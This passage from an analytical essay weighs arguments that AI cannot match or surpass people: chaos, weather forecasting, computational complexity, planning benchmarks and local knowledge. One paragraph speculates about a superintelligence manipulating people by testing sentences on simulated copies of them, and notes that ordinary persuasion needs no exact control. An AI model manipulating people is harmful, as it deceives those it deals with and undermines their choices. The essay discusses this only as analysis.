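An agent can also rely on odds. An insurer does not know which houses will burn down next year, but it can set a premium if it knows roughly how many will. Heninger and Johnson themselves say that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable when its exact path is not. The two exceptions they list are systems whose statistics drift unpredictably and systems that can settle into several quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. Past frequencies are a poor guide to both. An insurer in a changing climate has the first problem, so it should hold larger reserves than the historical record suggests.

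One reader of the post agreed that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but said this has little to do with how far it could surpass people. He imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually able and conscientious people working together at a hundred times human speed. He argued that it could not forecast next month's weather either, but would still outperform humanity at almost everything. A reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* similarly objected that Heninger had analysed a table with no player, and the path of an untouched ball does not show how well anyone can play.

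Both objections are correct. To address the second, a better test would compare the scores of good and bad pinball players. If skill made no difference, nobody would be an expert at the game. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument, if it worked, would count equally against human planning. A sceptic would therefore have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities that anyone could use, which continuing scientific progress makes hard to believe.

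Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI has little room to outperform people at the long-term tasks that matter most. They think intelligence helps more in short-term tasks, where detailed prediction is possible, than in long-term ones, where everyone relies on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, a human executive with AI advisers might do as well as an AI executive. AI Impacts doubts this argument because finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult, and because the Swedish figures might only mean that leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma, and that employers and voters accept somewhat lower intelligence to get them.

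### Predicting and copying people

If the brain is chaotic, nobody can predict everything a person will do. AI Impacts collected mixed evidence on whether it is. Single neurons can behave chaotically in realistic conditions. The retina responds regularly to a light that flashes up to nine times a second, but above fifteen flashes a second its response becomes chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic and becomes periodic when the animal recognises a smell it has learned. Recordings of the whole human brain are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. Where neurons are chaotic, their Lyapunov time is typically less than a second.

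Heninger and Johnson infer that a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate than some writers fear, because it could not run an exact copy of someone, try a thousand sentences on the copy and choose the one that works. A reader replied that people are easy to manipulate anyway, and that many human manipulators do it without special intelligence. The reply seems right about ordinary persuasion. Chaos rules out exact, long-term control of one person, but much of what advertisers and con artists already do doesn't require such control. A swindler can rely on lonely people's tendency to answer friendly letters without knowing what a victim's neurons will do.

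The consequences for building AI depend on the method. Some researchers use *whole brain emulation*, a simulation of a brain detailed enough to behave like the original, to put an upper bound on the difficulty of general AI, since engineers could copy the brain if everything else failed. The computing power needed depends on the level of detail. Estimates that treat the brain as a network of neurons range from $10^{12}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second, according to AI Impacts, whereas simulating the random motion of its molecules would take about $10^{43}$. Simulating the neurons is enough only if the molecular motion averages out. If chaos instead amplifies that motion until it changes what the neurons do, an exact copy of a particular brain may be impossible.

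By 2023, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the roundworm *C. elegans*, even though the worm has only 302 neurons and biologists had known how they connect since 1986. AI Impacts attributes this partly to a lack of funding.

A simulation can fail to track a particular brain and still think as well as one. A weather model that runs for a simulated year stops matching the real weather within weeks, but it goes on producing believable storms. One reader argued that people can reach the moon because their brains pick up regularities in the world, and that chaos cannot contribute anything to this that a random number generator could not. That may go too far, since the rabbits seem to use chaotic activity to store and quickly recall smells. But a computer can run chaotic equations, so it could use chaos in this way too. The argument from chaos therefore weakens brain emulation as a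 fallback, but it has little force against language models, which are not copies of brains.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith base their case that general AI is impossible on several properties, including chaos. *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) is the companion to their book's argument and uses the intelligence of an insect as the standard a machine would have to meet. Its argument has four premises and starts from the complexity of the world instead of the brain.

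1. An intelligent agent must be able to cope with an open environment, such as a forest or a city street.
2. Complex systems dominate such environments.
3. To build an agent, engineers need a mathematical model of how it will interact with its environment. They can write the equations themselves or fit a statistical model to data.
4. Neither method can produce an adequate model of a complex system.

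Therefore nobody can build an intelligent agent.

The argument depends mainly on its last premise. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems" such as a steam engine. A fixed list of variables describes everything relevant about the engine, whereas the list for a complex system changes, as when a child learns to swim and can then do new things. The engine is also *ergodic*. Over a long enough period, the time it spends in each region of its possible states is proportional to the size of that region, so a long record of its behaviour is a representative sample. Children in a playground are not ergodic. Patterns appear among them and then change for any number of reasons, so no record, however long, represents what they will do next. A complex system also follows different principles in different surroundings. For example, a housefly that flies competently outdoors becomes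 erratic behind a window pane.

If a complex system never yields representative samples, a machine learning model trained on its past will sooner or later fail. The paper's example is a self-driving car in San Francisco or in the mountains around Lake Tahoe. A flock of birds may fly low across the road while a child runs after a ball, or a confused pedestrian may stumble out of dense fog, and no training set contains every such combination.

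The example is out of date. Waymo's taxis have carried paying passengers in San Francisco without a human driver since 2023, and since June 2024 anyone there has been able to book one. The taxis show that an agent can cope with a crowded street even though its training data left out most of what might happen there. They are not proof that a machine can drive anywhere, since they work in areas Waymo has mapped and can get advice from remote staff.

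The car also shows what is wrong with the premise about engineering. Landgrebe and Smith hold that if a device works, somebody has built or could build a mathematical model of how it works. Even if this is true, that model describes only the device. A thermostat can be modelled very simply, and it keeps a room at 20 degrees without any model of the weather outside, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. The premise requires much more, a model of everything the device will meet. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's essay on the book, observes that people build complex systems they do not understand all the time. The reviewer suggests that complexity might be a better argument against formal guarantees of AI safety than against AI.

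In the book, Landgrebe and Smith say that by "impossible" they mean mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem. (Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.) But in the 2021 paper they say only that nobody can build the agent with "the mathematics which exists today", and they allow that other methods might follow if mathematics and physics changed fundamentally. In the book's second edition, from 2025, they keep the core argument and say it already applies to large language models.

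### Rapaport's reply

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2024) separates the claim that nobody now knows how to model complex systems from the claim that nobody ever could. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first. Their book offers no proof about complex systems comparable to Turing's, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that the program exists. It relies on the difficulty of existing methods and on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. A physicist living before Newton could have ruled out calculus on similar grounds.

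Rapaport's main reply is that AI does not need to replicate the brain. He says that one system *emulates* another if it produces the same behaviour by the same internal procedure, and *simulates* it if it produces the same behaviour by any procedure. Two programs that sort lists correctly by different methods, for example, simulate but do not emulate each other. He argues that general AI requires only simulation, and that a machine need not match any particular person, only fall within the range of human abilities. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to proving that no ladder can reach the moon and concluding that nobody can get there.

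He adds that people have no adequate models of complex systems either (the parity objection again). Human drivers make mistakes, so a fair test of self-driving cars is whether they have fewer serious accidents than people do, not whether anyone can prove them safe. Partial models may even be better than complete ones. A hot-air balloon pilot needs to know the temperature of the air inside the balloon, and a list of every molecule's position would only be a distraction.

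Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never asked for perfection. They claim that nobody can model a system like the brain at any level of exactness, and that this holds even for a parrot looking for food. When Rapaport asks what turbulence has to do with thinking, they reject the question because blood flows turbulently through the vessels that supply the brain. Their first reply corrects a misreading, but it also makes their claim easier to test, because a single good approximate model of a complex system would be a counterexample.

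Rapaport shows that the impossibility argument fails, but not that general AI is possible. An approximate model may or may not be good enough to act on, and we can only find out from results on a given task.

### Weather forecasting as a test

Weather is a good test case. Landgrebe and Smith call it a complex system and cite forecasts, which they say are "never accurate over longer periods", as evidence that models of such systems fail. Heninger and Johnson use it as their standard example of chaos. Meteorologists also score their forecasts every day against what happened.

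A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. A learned model instead uses a neural network, trained on decades of past weather, to predict the atmosphere some hours ahead, and then uses each prediction as the input for the next. This method should fail if complex systems yield no representative training data.

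In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the world's best physics-based weather models, put a learned model called AIFS into daily use beside it. The centre reported that AIFS was up to 20 percent better than the physics-based model on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. The physics-based model had a finer grid, with cells about 9 kilometres across, compared with 28 for AIFS.

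Forecasters deal with chaos by running an *ensemble*, many forecasts from slightly different starting points, and they estimate the odds from how far the forecasts spread. Learned models can do this too. Google DeepMind's GenCast, described in *Nature* in December 2024, produces ensemble forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Its designers trained it on weather up to 2018 and tested it on weather from 2019. It beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2 percent of 1,320 targets, each a combination of a quantity such as wind speed, a height in the atmosphere and a lead time. ECMWF added an ensemble version of its own learned model in July 2025.

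These results weaken the premise that complex systems cannot be modelled adequately, especially the claim that their past is useless as training data. The weather of 2019 did not repeat that of any earlier year, but earlier years were similar enough for a network to learn from. "Adequate" has to mean adequate for some purpose, and a forecast that gives five days' warning of a cyclone is adequate for evacuating a town. The networks' training data did come from a physics-based model that filled the gaps between past observations, and in daily use AIFS starts from an estimate of the current weather that ECMWF makes in a similar way. This reliance on physics does not affect the argument, because a physics-based model is also a mathematical model running on a computer.

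The forecast horizon remains. One system can beat another at 15 days even if both forecasts are poor by then, and neither system can predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now. Heninger and Johnson note that forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace. They guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder, as one would expect from the logarithm in the formula.

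One experiment suggests that the limit of weather prediction may be further away than meteorologists had thought. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, until its forecasts for 2020 matched what had happened. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on knowledge of the later weather. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different learned model, the improvement peaked at 21 percent, on the fourth day.

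Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that this second model, Pangu-Weather, does not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors that physics-based models show. A model without this growth will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

Success with weather doesn't guarantee success with other complex systems. The atmosphere obeys the same physics every year, and the same few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and wind, describe it. Weather forecasting therefore tests the claims about chaos and unrepresentative records better than the claim about lists of variables that change. In a market, a new kind of financial product can appear overnight. Forecasts also don't affect the weather, whereas traders act on any pattern they find in prices, which tends to remove it. A learned model of a market therefore faces a difficulty that GenCast does not. The same difficulty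 limits how far ahead human traders can predict, so it doesn't give them an advantage over machines.

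## Whether planning and learning take too much computation

A delivery driver with 20 stops can know the exact distance between every pair of them and still not know the shortest route. The difficulty is the number of possible orders, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ (20 × 19 × 18 and so on down to 1), rather than missing facts or chaos. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would take 77 years to check them all, and adding a 21st stop would raise that to about 1,600 years. Computer scientists call this rapid growth in possibilities *combinatorial explosion*. It is the basis of the complaint that an AI system could have all the relevant facts and still be unable to work out what to do.

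Faster computers help only a little. An agent that can choose among ten actions at each step has $10^{20}$ possible sequences over 20 steps, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further ahead in the same time.

But the number of possible plans is a poor guide to how hard it is to find the best one, because a planner doesn't have to check them all. Suppose the driver has made ten particular stops and is now at the last of them. The best way to finish doesn't depend on the order of the earlier stops, so a program can keep only the shortest route through those ten stops to that point. Richard Bellman published this method in 1962, and Michael Held and Richard Karp published it independently the same year. For 20 stops it needs roughly $2^{20} \times 20^2$ steps, about 400 million, which takes less than a second. The work still more than doubles with each extra stop,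 so the method becomes impractical at around 50 stops.

### The frame problem

Early AI researchers met a related difficulty, the original *frame problem*, when they tried to make programs reason about actions by logical proof. An axiom that states what an action changes doesn't imply that everything else stays the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the problem in 1969. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write 100,000 such statements.

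Programmers soon found ways around it. In STRIPS, a planner from 1971, an action changes only the facts listed as its effects. In 1991 Raymond Reiter did something similar in logic by writing, for each fact, one axiom that lists all the actions that can change it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought a deeper problem remained, and in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) he illustrated it with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of its plans before acting. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their last model, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones,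 but its bomb explodes while it is still identifying thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

R2D1 fails because it has to examine each fact before dismissing it, which takes as long as reasoning with it. In 2000, the philosopher Jerry Fodor generalised the worry. He argued that almost any belief can turn out to bear on any other, so a mind that reasons well seems to need access to everything it knows. The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, restates this as a claim about computation. On his reading, human-level thought may require solving the frame problem, which is intractable in its general form. He says "may" because Fodor never claimed that people solve the general form exactly.

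Hubert Dreyfus had already argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that no list of facts and rules could solve the problem. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner, and either could decide the race. A program could have a rule for when allergies matter, but it would need another rule to recognise when that rule applies, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they don't start from a list. Their bodies, needs and past experience make some things stand out, and they never consider the rest.

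### What language models changed

Training stores information across a language model's parameters, so the model has no list of facts to go through either. The attention mechanism determines how strongly each word in the text affects the processing of the others. For a text of a given length, a typical model does about the same amount of calculation for every word it writes, roughly two operations for each parameter it uses. It does no extra calculation to rule out irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the walls. Anyone who asks a chatbot to help plan a picnic will get advice about food, weather and allergies without a long delay.

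Dreyfus was therefore largely right about the programs of his time, and right that a sense of relevance does not have to come from explicit rules. In the 1992 edition of his book, he also doubted that a neural network would generalise as people do unless it shared their needs and had a similar body. He seems to have been wrong about that, because language models learned a good deal of what people find relevant from text alone.

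What AI models have learned can mislead them in unusual cases. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in 2024 by adding irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small ones. Every number matters in most school problems, so the models had learned to use them all, which was reasonable but failed here. Newer models do better at arithmetic, but any learned sense of relevance can fail in this way when a situation only looks familiar. The failure comes from the experience a model learned from, so a robot would not necessarily avoid it by thinking for longer.

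### What the theorems on planning prove

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its description. The class P contains the problems, called tractable, that a program can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the size, however long it takes. Each class includes the one before it, and most experts believe that all three differ, but nobody has proved it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it, so it is as hard as any of them.

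In classical planning, the agent knows the starting situation, each action has definite effects, and nothing else changes the world. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. One reason is that plans can be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

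Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied planning with chance events in 1987. If the agent always sees the exact state of the world, it can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. That can still be too long, since the control room with 300 switches has $2^{300}$ states. If the agent sees only part of the information about the state, deciding whether any policy reaches a given level of expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even over a limited number of steps.

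The parity objection applies here too, since these theorems cover every possible algorithm, including whatever human brains compute.

### Why hard problems have easy cases

A problem is hard in this sense if its worst cases are hard, but an agent may never meet cases like those. One example is Blocksworld, a standard test in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. But it is easy to find a plan that works. The arm can put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block.

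The driver's problem is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest possible. Protein folding has been proved hard too, but *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* argues that natural proteins bear almost no resemblance to the adversarial cases used in those proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could therefore learn to predict their shapes from known structures and evolutionary data, without a method that works for every conceivable protein.

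Agents can also make a hard problem easier by settling for a good solution instead of the best one. A dispatcher who divides the 20 stops into four districts of five has to compare only 24 orders of the districts and 120 orders of the stops within each district, about 500 in all. The route may be a little longer than the best one. This is abstraction, and how well it works depends on choosing sensible districts.

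Approximation also has limits. If the distances are the same in both directions and a detour is never shorter than the direct way, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 quickly finds a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest. But if the distances can be any numbers, guaranteeing a route within any fixed percentage of the shortest is as hard as finding the shortest. So approximation works for the driver because geography constrains the distances, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether other kinds of work have enough structure for it to work there too.

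An agent that can replan can ignore most of what might go wrong until it happens. FF-Replan, the program that won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty in 2004, ignored the probabilities it was given. It planned as if each action had one certain result, and planned again whenever something else happened. Other researchers then designed problems to defeat it. In one, a car can take a short road with no spare tyres along it or a longer road with plenty. A planner that ignores punctures chooses the short road and gets stranded when a tyre goes flat. Replanning, like controlling a chaotic system, does not help after an irreversible mistake.

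### A proof that AI cannot learn to be human-like

Modern AI systems acquire most of their abilities by learning, so a sceptic can also argue that learning takes too much computation. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, present or future, and has perfect data. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, each containing a situation and something a person might do in it. Each situation is described by a string of $n$ bits, and the program she produces may not exceed a given size $K$.

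Her task, *AI-by-Learning*, is to find an algorithm $A$ that satisfies

$$P(A \text{ responds as a person might}) \ge g + \epsilon(n).$$

$P$ is the probability for a situation drawn at random. $g$ is the success rate of random guessing, which equals the fraction of possible behaviours in a given situation that a person might show. $A$ has to beat $g$ by a margin of $\epsilon(n)$, and Ingenia has to succeed only with some probability $\delta(n)$. Both $\epsilon(n)$ and $\delta(n)$ may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of $n$. If every situation allowed two behaviours and only one was human-like, an algorithm that was right 51 percent of the time would pass.

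The proof is a *reduction*, which means it shows that a fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve a problem already known to be hard. That problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, concerns a source of random examples, each consisting of a string of $n$ bits and a one-bit label. The goal is to determine whether some efficient program no longer than $k$ predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is intractable, even though they are very different.

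Suppose Ingenia had a fast method. Someone facing Perfect-vs-Chance could give it the examples, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour, and test the resulting algorithm on fresh examples. They would repeat this many times and keep the best result. If it clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist. If it didn't, they could be almost certain that no perfect program existed. Ingenia's method would then solve an intractable problem quickly, so she cannot have such a method. Like similar proofs, this one assumes that no fast program, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP.

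Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They extend the conclusion to separate capacities such as language and reasoning, because an engineer who could build each of these and quickly join them together would have solved the whole problem.

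*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in van Rooij and colleagues' proof. They introduce $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a program can sample from efficiently. The reduction requires this broader definition because it gives Ingenia's method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method could fail on those examples and still work well on human behaviour. The proof therefore establishes only that no fast method can learn everything, which researchers have known in some form since the 1980s.

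He also shows that the same proof would rule out many easy tasks. The mathematics would be the same if "human behaviour" were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. It ignores the structure in human behaviour, which is considerable. For example, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess. A network whose design suits the structure of its data can use that structure to learn things that a blind search would never find.

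A defender might reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, so their behaviour includes the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy answers that their written working would be part of the data, which makes learning easier, and that the algorithms people follow in practice probably already exist as computer code. He grants that some human output is unpredictable, such as a message encrypted with a secret random key, but building a human-like AI doesn't require predicting such output. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, argues more generally that learned models use probability to handle cases that are too hard to compute. For example, a model that can't predict the next card from a shuffled pack can still learn the odds of each card.

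Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as an argument about AI, though he notes that he has not shown that human behaviour is learnable. The low bar that van Rooij and colleagues set also counts against their claim that existing systems "fail to capture the distribution of human behaviour even approximately". A language model chooses each next word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so random guessing would almost never be right. Models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, and they usually improve when they see more of the preceding text, even though the extra text makes the situation more complex.

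Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if physical processes produced human minds, and producing such minds is intractable, then either the accepted view of P and NP is wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This doesn't seem to follow, because intractability describes how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and a single case of fixed size can need a lot of computation and still be feasible. Evolution had a whole planet and billions of years. A sceptic could accept that minds are possible and still hold that producing them takes a great deal of computation, which would be a reason to expect general AI later.

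### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a famous conjecture about the hardness of a problem called 3-SAT, turned out to be false. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of $n$ yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and it holds if at least one variable has its named value. Trying every assignment takes $2^n$ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed ETH in 1999, conjectured that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

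OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a polynomial factor,

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, so the hypothesis is false. A stronger version called SETH is then false too, as Fortnow explains in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

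Many other hardness claims rested on these two conjectures. If ETH had been true, finding $k$ people who all know one another in a crowd of $n$ would have taken about as long as checking every group of $k$. SETH supported similar claims about problems that a computer can already solve fairly quickly, such as comparing every pair in a large collection of records. These claims may still be true, but the two conjectures no longer support them.

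The refutation does not change the results on planning. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete whether or not ETH holds, and P versus NP remains open. The new algorithm does not speed up the driver's problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also does not affect the proof about Dr. Ingenia, which relies on the broader assumption about NP.

The case for believing that P and NP differ is stronger than it ever was for the narrower conjectures, as Gasarch explains in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). A fast algorithm for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, would give fast algorithms for everything in NP, which is hard to believe. For some narrower conjectures, the main evidence was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm without finding one. An argument against AI that depends on this kind of evidence is less secure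 now that AI systems are also searching for faster algorithms.

The algorithm has changed nothing in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every assignment unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, while the observable universe has fewer than $2^{300}$ atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat CDCL, the method behind practical SAT solvers. When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, a CDCL solver works out which guesses caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. Such solvers handle some industrial problems with millions of variables, although they take exponential time in the worst case.

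### Planning tests

Early tests of language models gave sceptics good evidence. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, contains several hundred Blocksworld problems and disguised versions that keep the same logic but change the words. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and fewer than 5 percent of the disguised ones, which suggested that it relied on familiar wording. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post from 2024, treated such failures as some of the best evidence that language models might be incapable of general reasoning. It also noted that the disguise used English words in unnatural ways, with objects that "feast" one another, and that a fully scrambled version would confuse people too.

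Within months its author added a note that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, should change readers' minds. The model solved 98 percent of the ordinary problems and 53 percent of the disguised ones, but only about a quarter of a set with more blocks and longer plans. A conventional planning program solved all of these problems in about a quarter of a second each.

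Apple researchers reported a similar collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of increasing difficulty, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, though they had room for more, and giving them the solution method hardly helped.

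Critics responded within days. Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models scored zero for not solving them. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, too many to write out within the models' length limit. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models wrote it correctly. His objections don't explain every failure, since models were already failing with about ten disks, where the answer would have fitted. But the Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning, because a simple rule gives every move without any search. The difficulty is in following a long procedure without making a mistake.

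By the end of 2025 the gap had narrowed a good deal. Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested models on problems based on a recent international planning competition. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. It still did worse when they replaced the meaningful names in the problems with random ones, but the drop was smaller than in earlier models. An agent also doesn't have to do all the planning itself, because its scaffold can let it run a planner such as LAMA.

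Mathematical proof is a harder test than any of these puzzles. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and Fortnow notes that if P equalled NP, there would be a fast way to find any reasonably short proof. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. By November 2026, AI models were finding new proofs, including the refutation of ETH, although P versus NP was still open. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, attribute rising test scores partly to test questions that leaked into the training data, but that cannot explain proofs that nobody had found before. A question now raised in Computational Complexity is what people could do if P equalled NP, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot already do by other means.

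AI has therefore searched enormous spaces well despite combinatorial explosion. But Mukunda had already accepted that AI could do well in subjects such as mathematics, which have clear answers and rapid feedback. A failed proof also does no harm, unlike a mistake by a builder or manager.

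## Local, unwritten and rare knowledge

A mathematical problem usually fits on a page, and the published literature contains whatever else a solver needs, but builders and shop managers depend on facts that nobody has written down. For work like theirs, sceptics mainly object that AI systems never receive those facts.

A model might fail to acquire three kinds of knowledge. *Local knowledge* concerns one place at one time, such as which forklift in a warehouse is idle this afternoon. A *tacit skill* is something people can do but cannot explain, such as keeping a bicycle upright. *Rare cases* are situations that happen too seldom to learn from, such as a light aircraft landing on a motorway. A sceptic who switches between the three can always find something that AI has not mastered, so it helps to ask separately what AI would need to master each one.

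### Knowledge of time and place

The classic account of local knowledge is the economist Hayek's argument against central planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek conceded that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half empty. A planning office cannot get this sort of knowledge from statistics, because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may affect the decision.

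A newly trained language model is in much the same position as the planning office. It has learned from more scientific writing than any committee could read, but it has no information about which steamer is leaving half empty tonight. More training would not help, because the ship will have left before the next model is ready.

Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", but his argument doesn't depend on that person being human. A company can run thousands of copies of a model and give each one the bookings, messages and stock records of a single warehouse. Hayek also explained how prices let people with only local knowledge respond to distant events. If a source of tin disappears, manufacturers elsewhere can adjust as long as they know that tin has become more expensive, even if they don't know why.

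The obstacle for AI is access to this knowledge. Firms now record much that only their employees would have known in 1945, but not what people say on the loading dock. An estate agent who profits from hearing about a sale first has a reason to keep it out of any shared system. Hayek noted that other people can use such knowledge only with its owner's active cooperation. Newcomers of any kind face this barrier, though colleagues will tell a new employee things over lunch that they would never type into a database. An AI agent that gains access also needs to remember what it learns, through notes or continual learning, so that it doesn't have to keep asking the same questions.

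### Looking instead of storing

An agent that can observe its surroundings directly can also manage with far fewer stored facts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks based a research programme at MIT on this idea. Most AI researchers at the time wrote programs that built a detailed description of their surroundings and reasoned about that description. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) replied that "the world is its own best model", because it contains every detail and is always up to date. He wrote that the trick is to sense it appropriately and often enough.

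Two of his robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars with four infrared sensors that detected only whether something was near. The control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates, which left no room for a map. One layer steered the car away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third made it follow anything that moved. Together, the layers made the car chase people without running into them.

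Suppose that 5 percent of the facts about a shop's shelves change every day. If an agent memorised them all, about half would be out of date after two weeks. An agent that checks the shelf when a customer asks only needs to store where to look and how to read the label. How often it must check depends on how fast things change. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 15 centimetres between checks if a car's sensors check ten times a second, but three metres if they check every two seconds.

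But looking only shows an agent how things are now. The agent can't see what an action would do without trying it, which is easy for a programmer who can run a test and undo the change, but unacceptable for a surgeon. An agent also has to know what is worth looking at, which was Salvatier's difficulty with the stairs. A lesser limit is that looking doesn't tell a robot where it has already been. Brooks co-founded iRobot, whose first Roomba, released in 2002, cleaned floors without a map. In 2015 the company added a map so that the robot would not keep cleaning the same patch.

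Brooks thought that systems which only manipulate symbols would fail because they lack contact with the world, and critics of language models have made a similar case. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to imitate their messages and eventually takes the place of one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never encountered bears or sticks.

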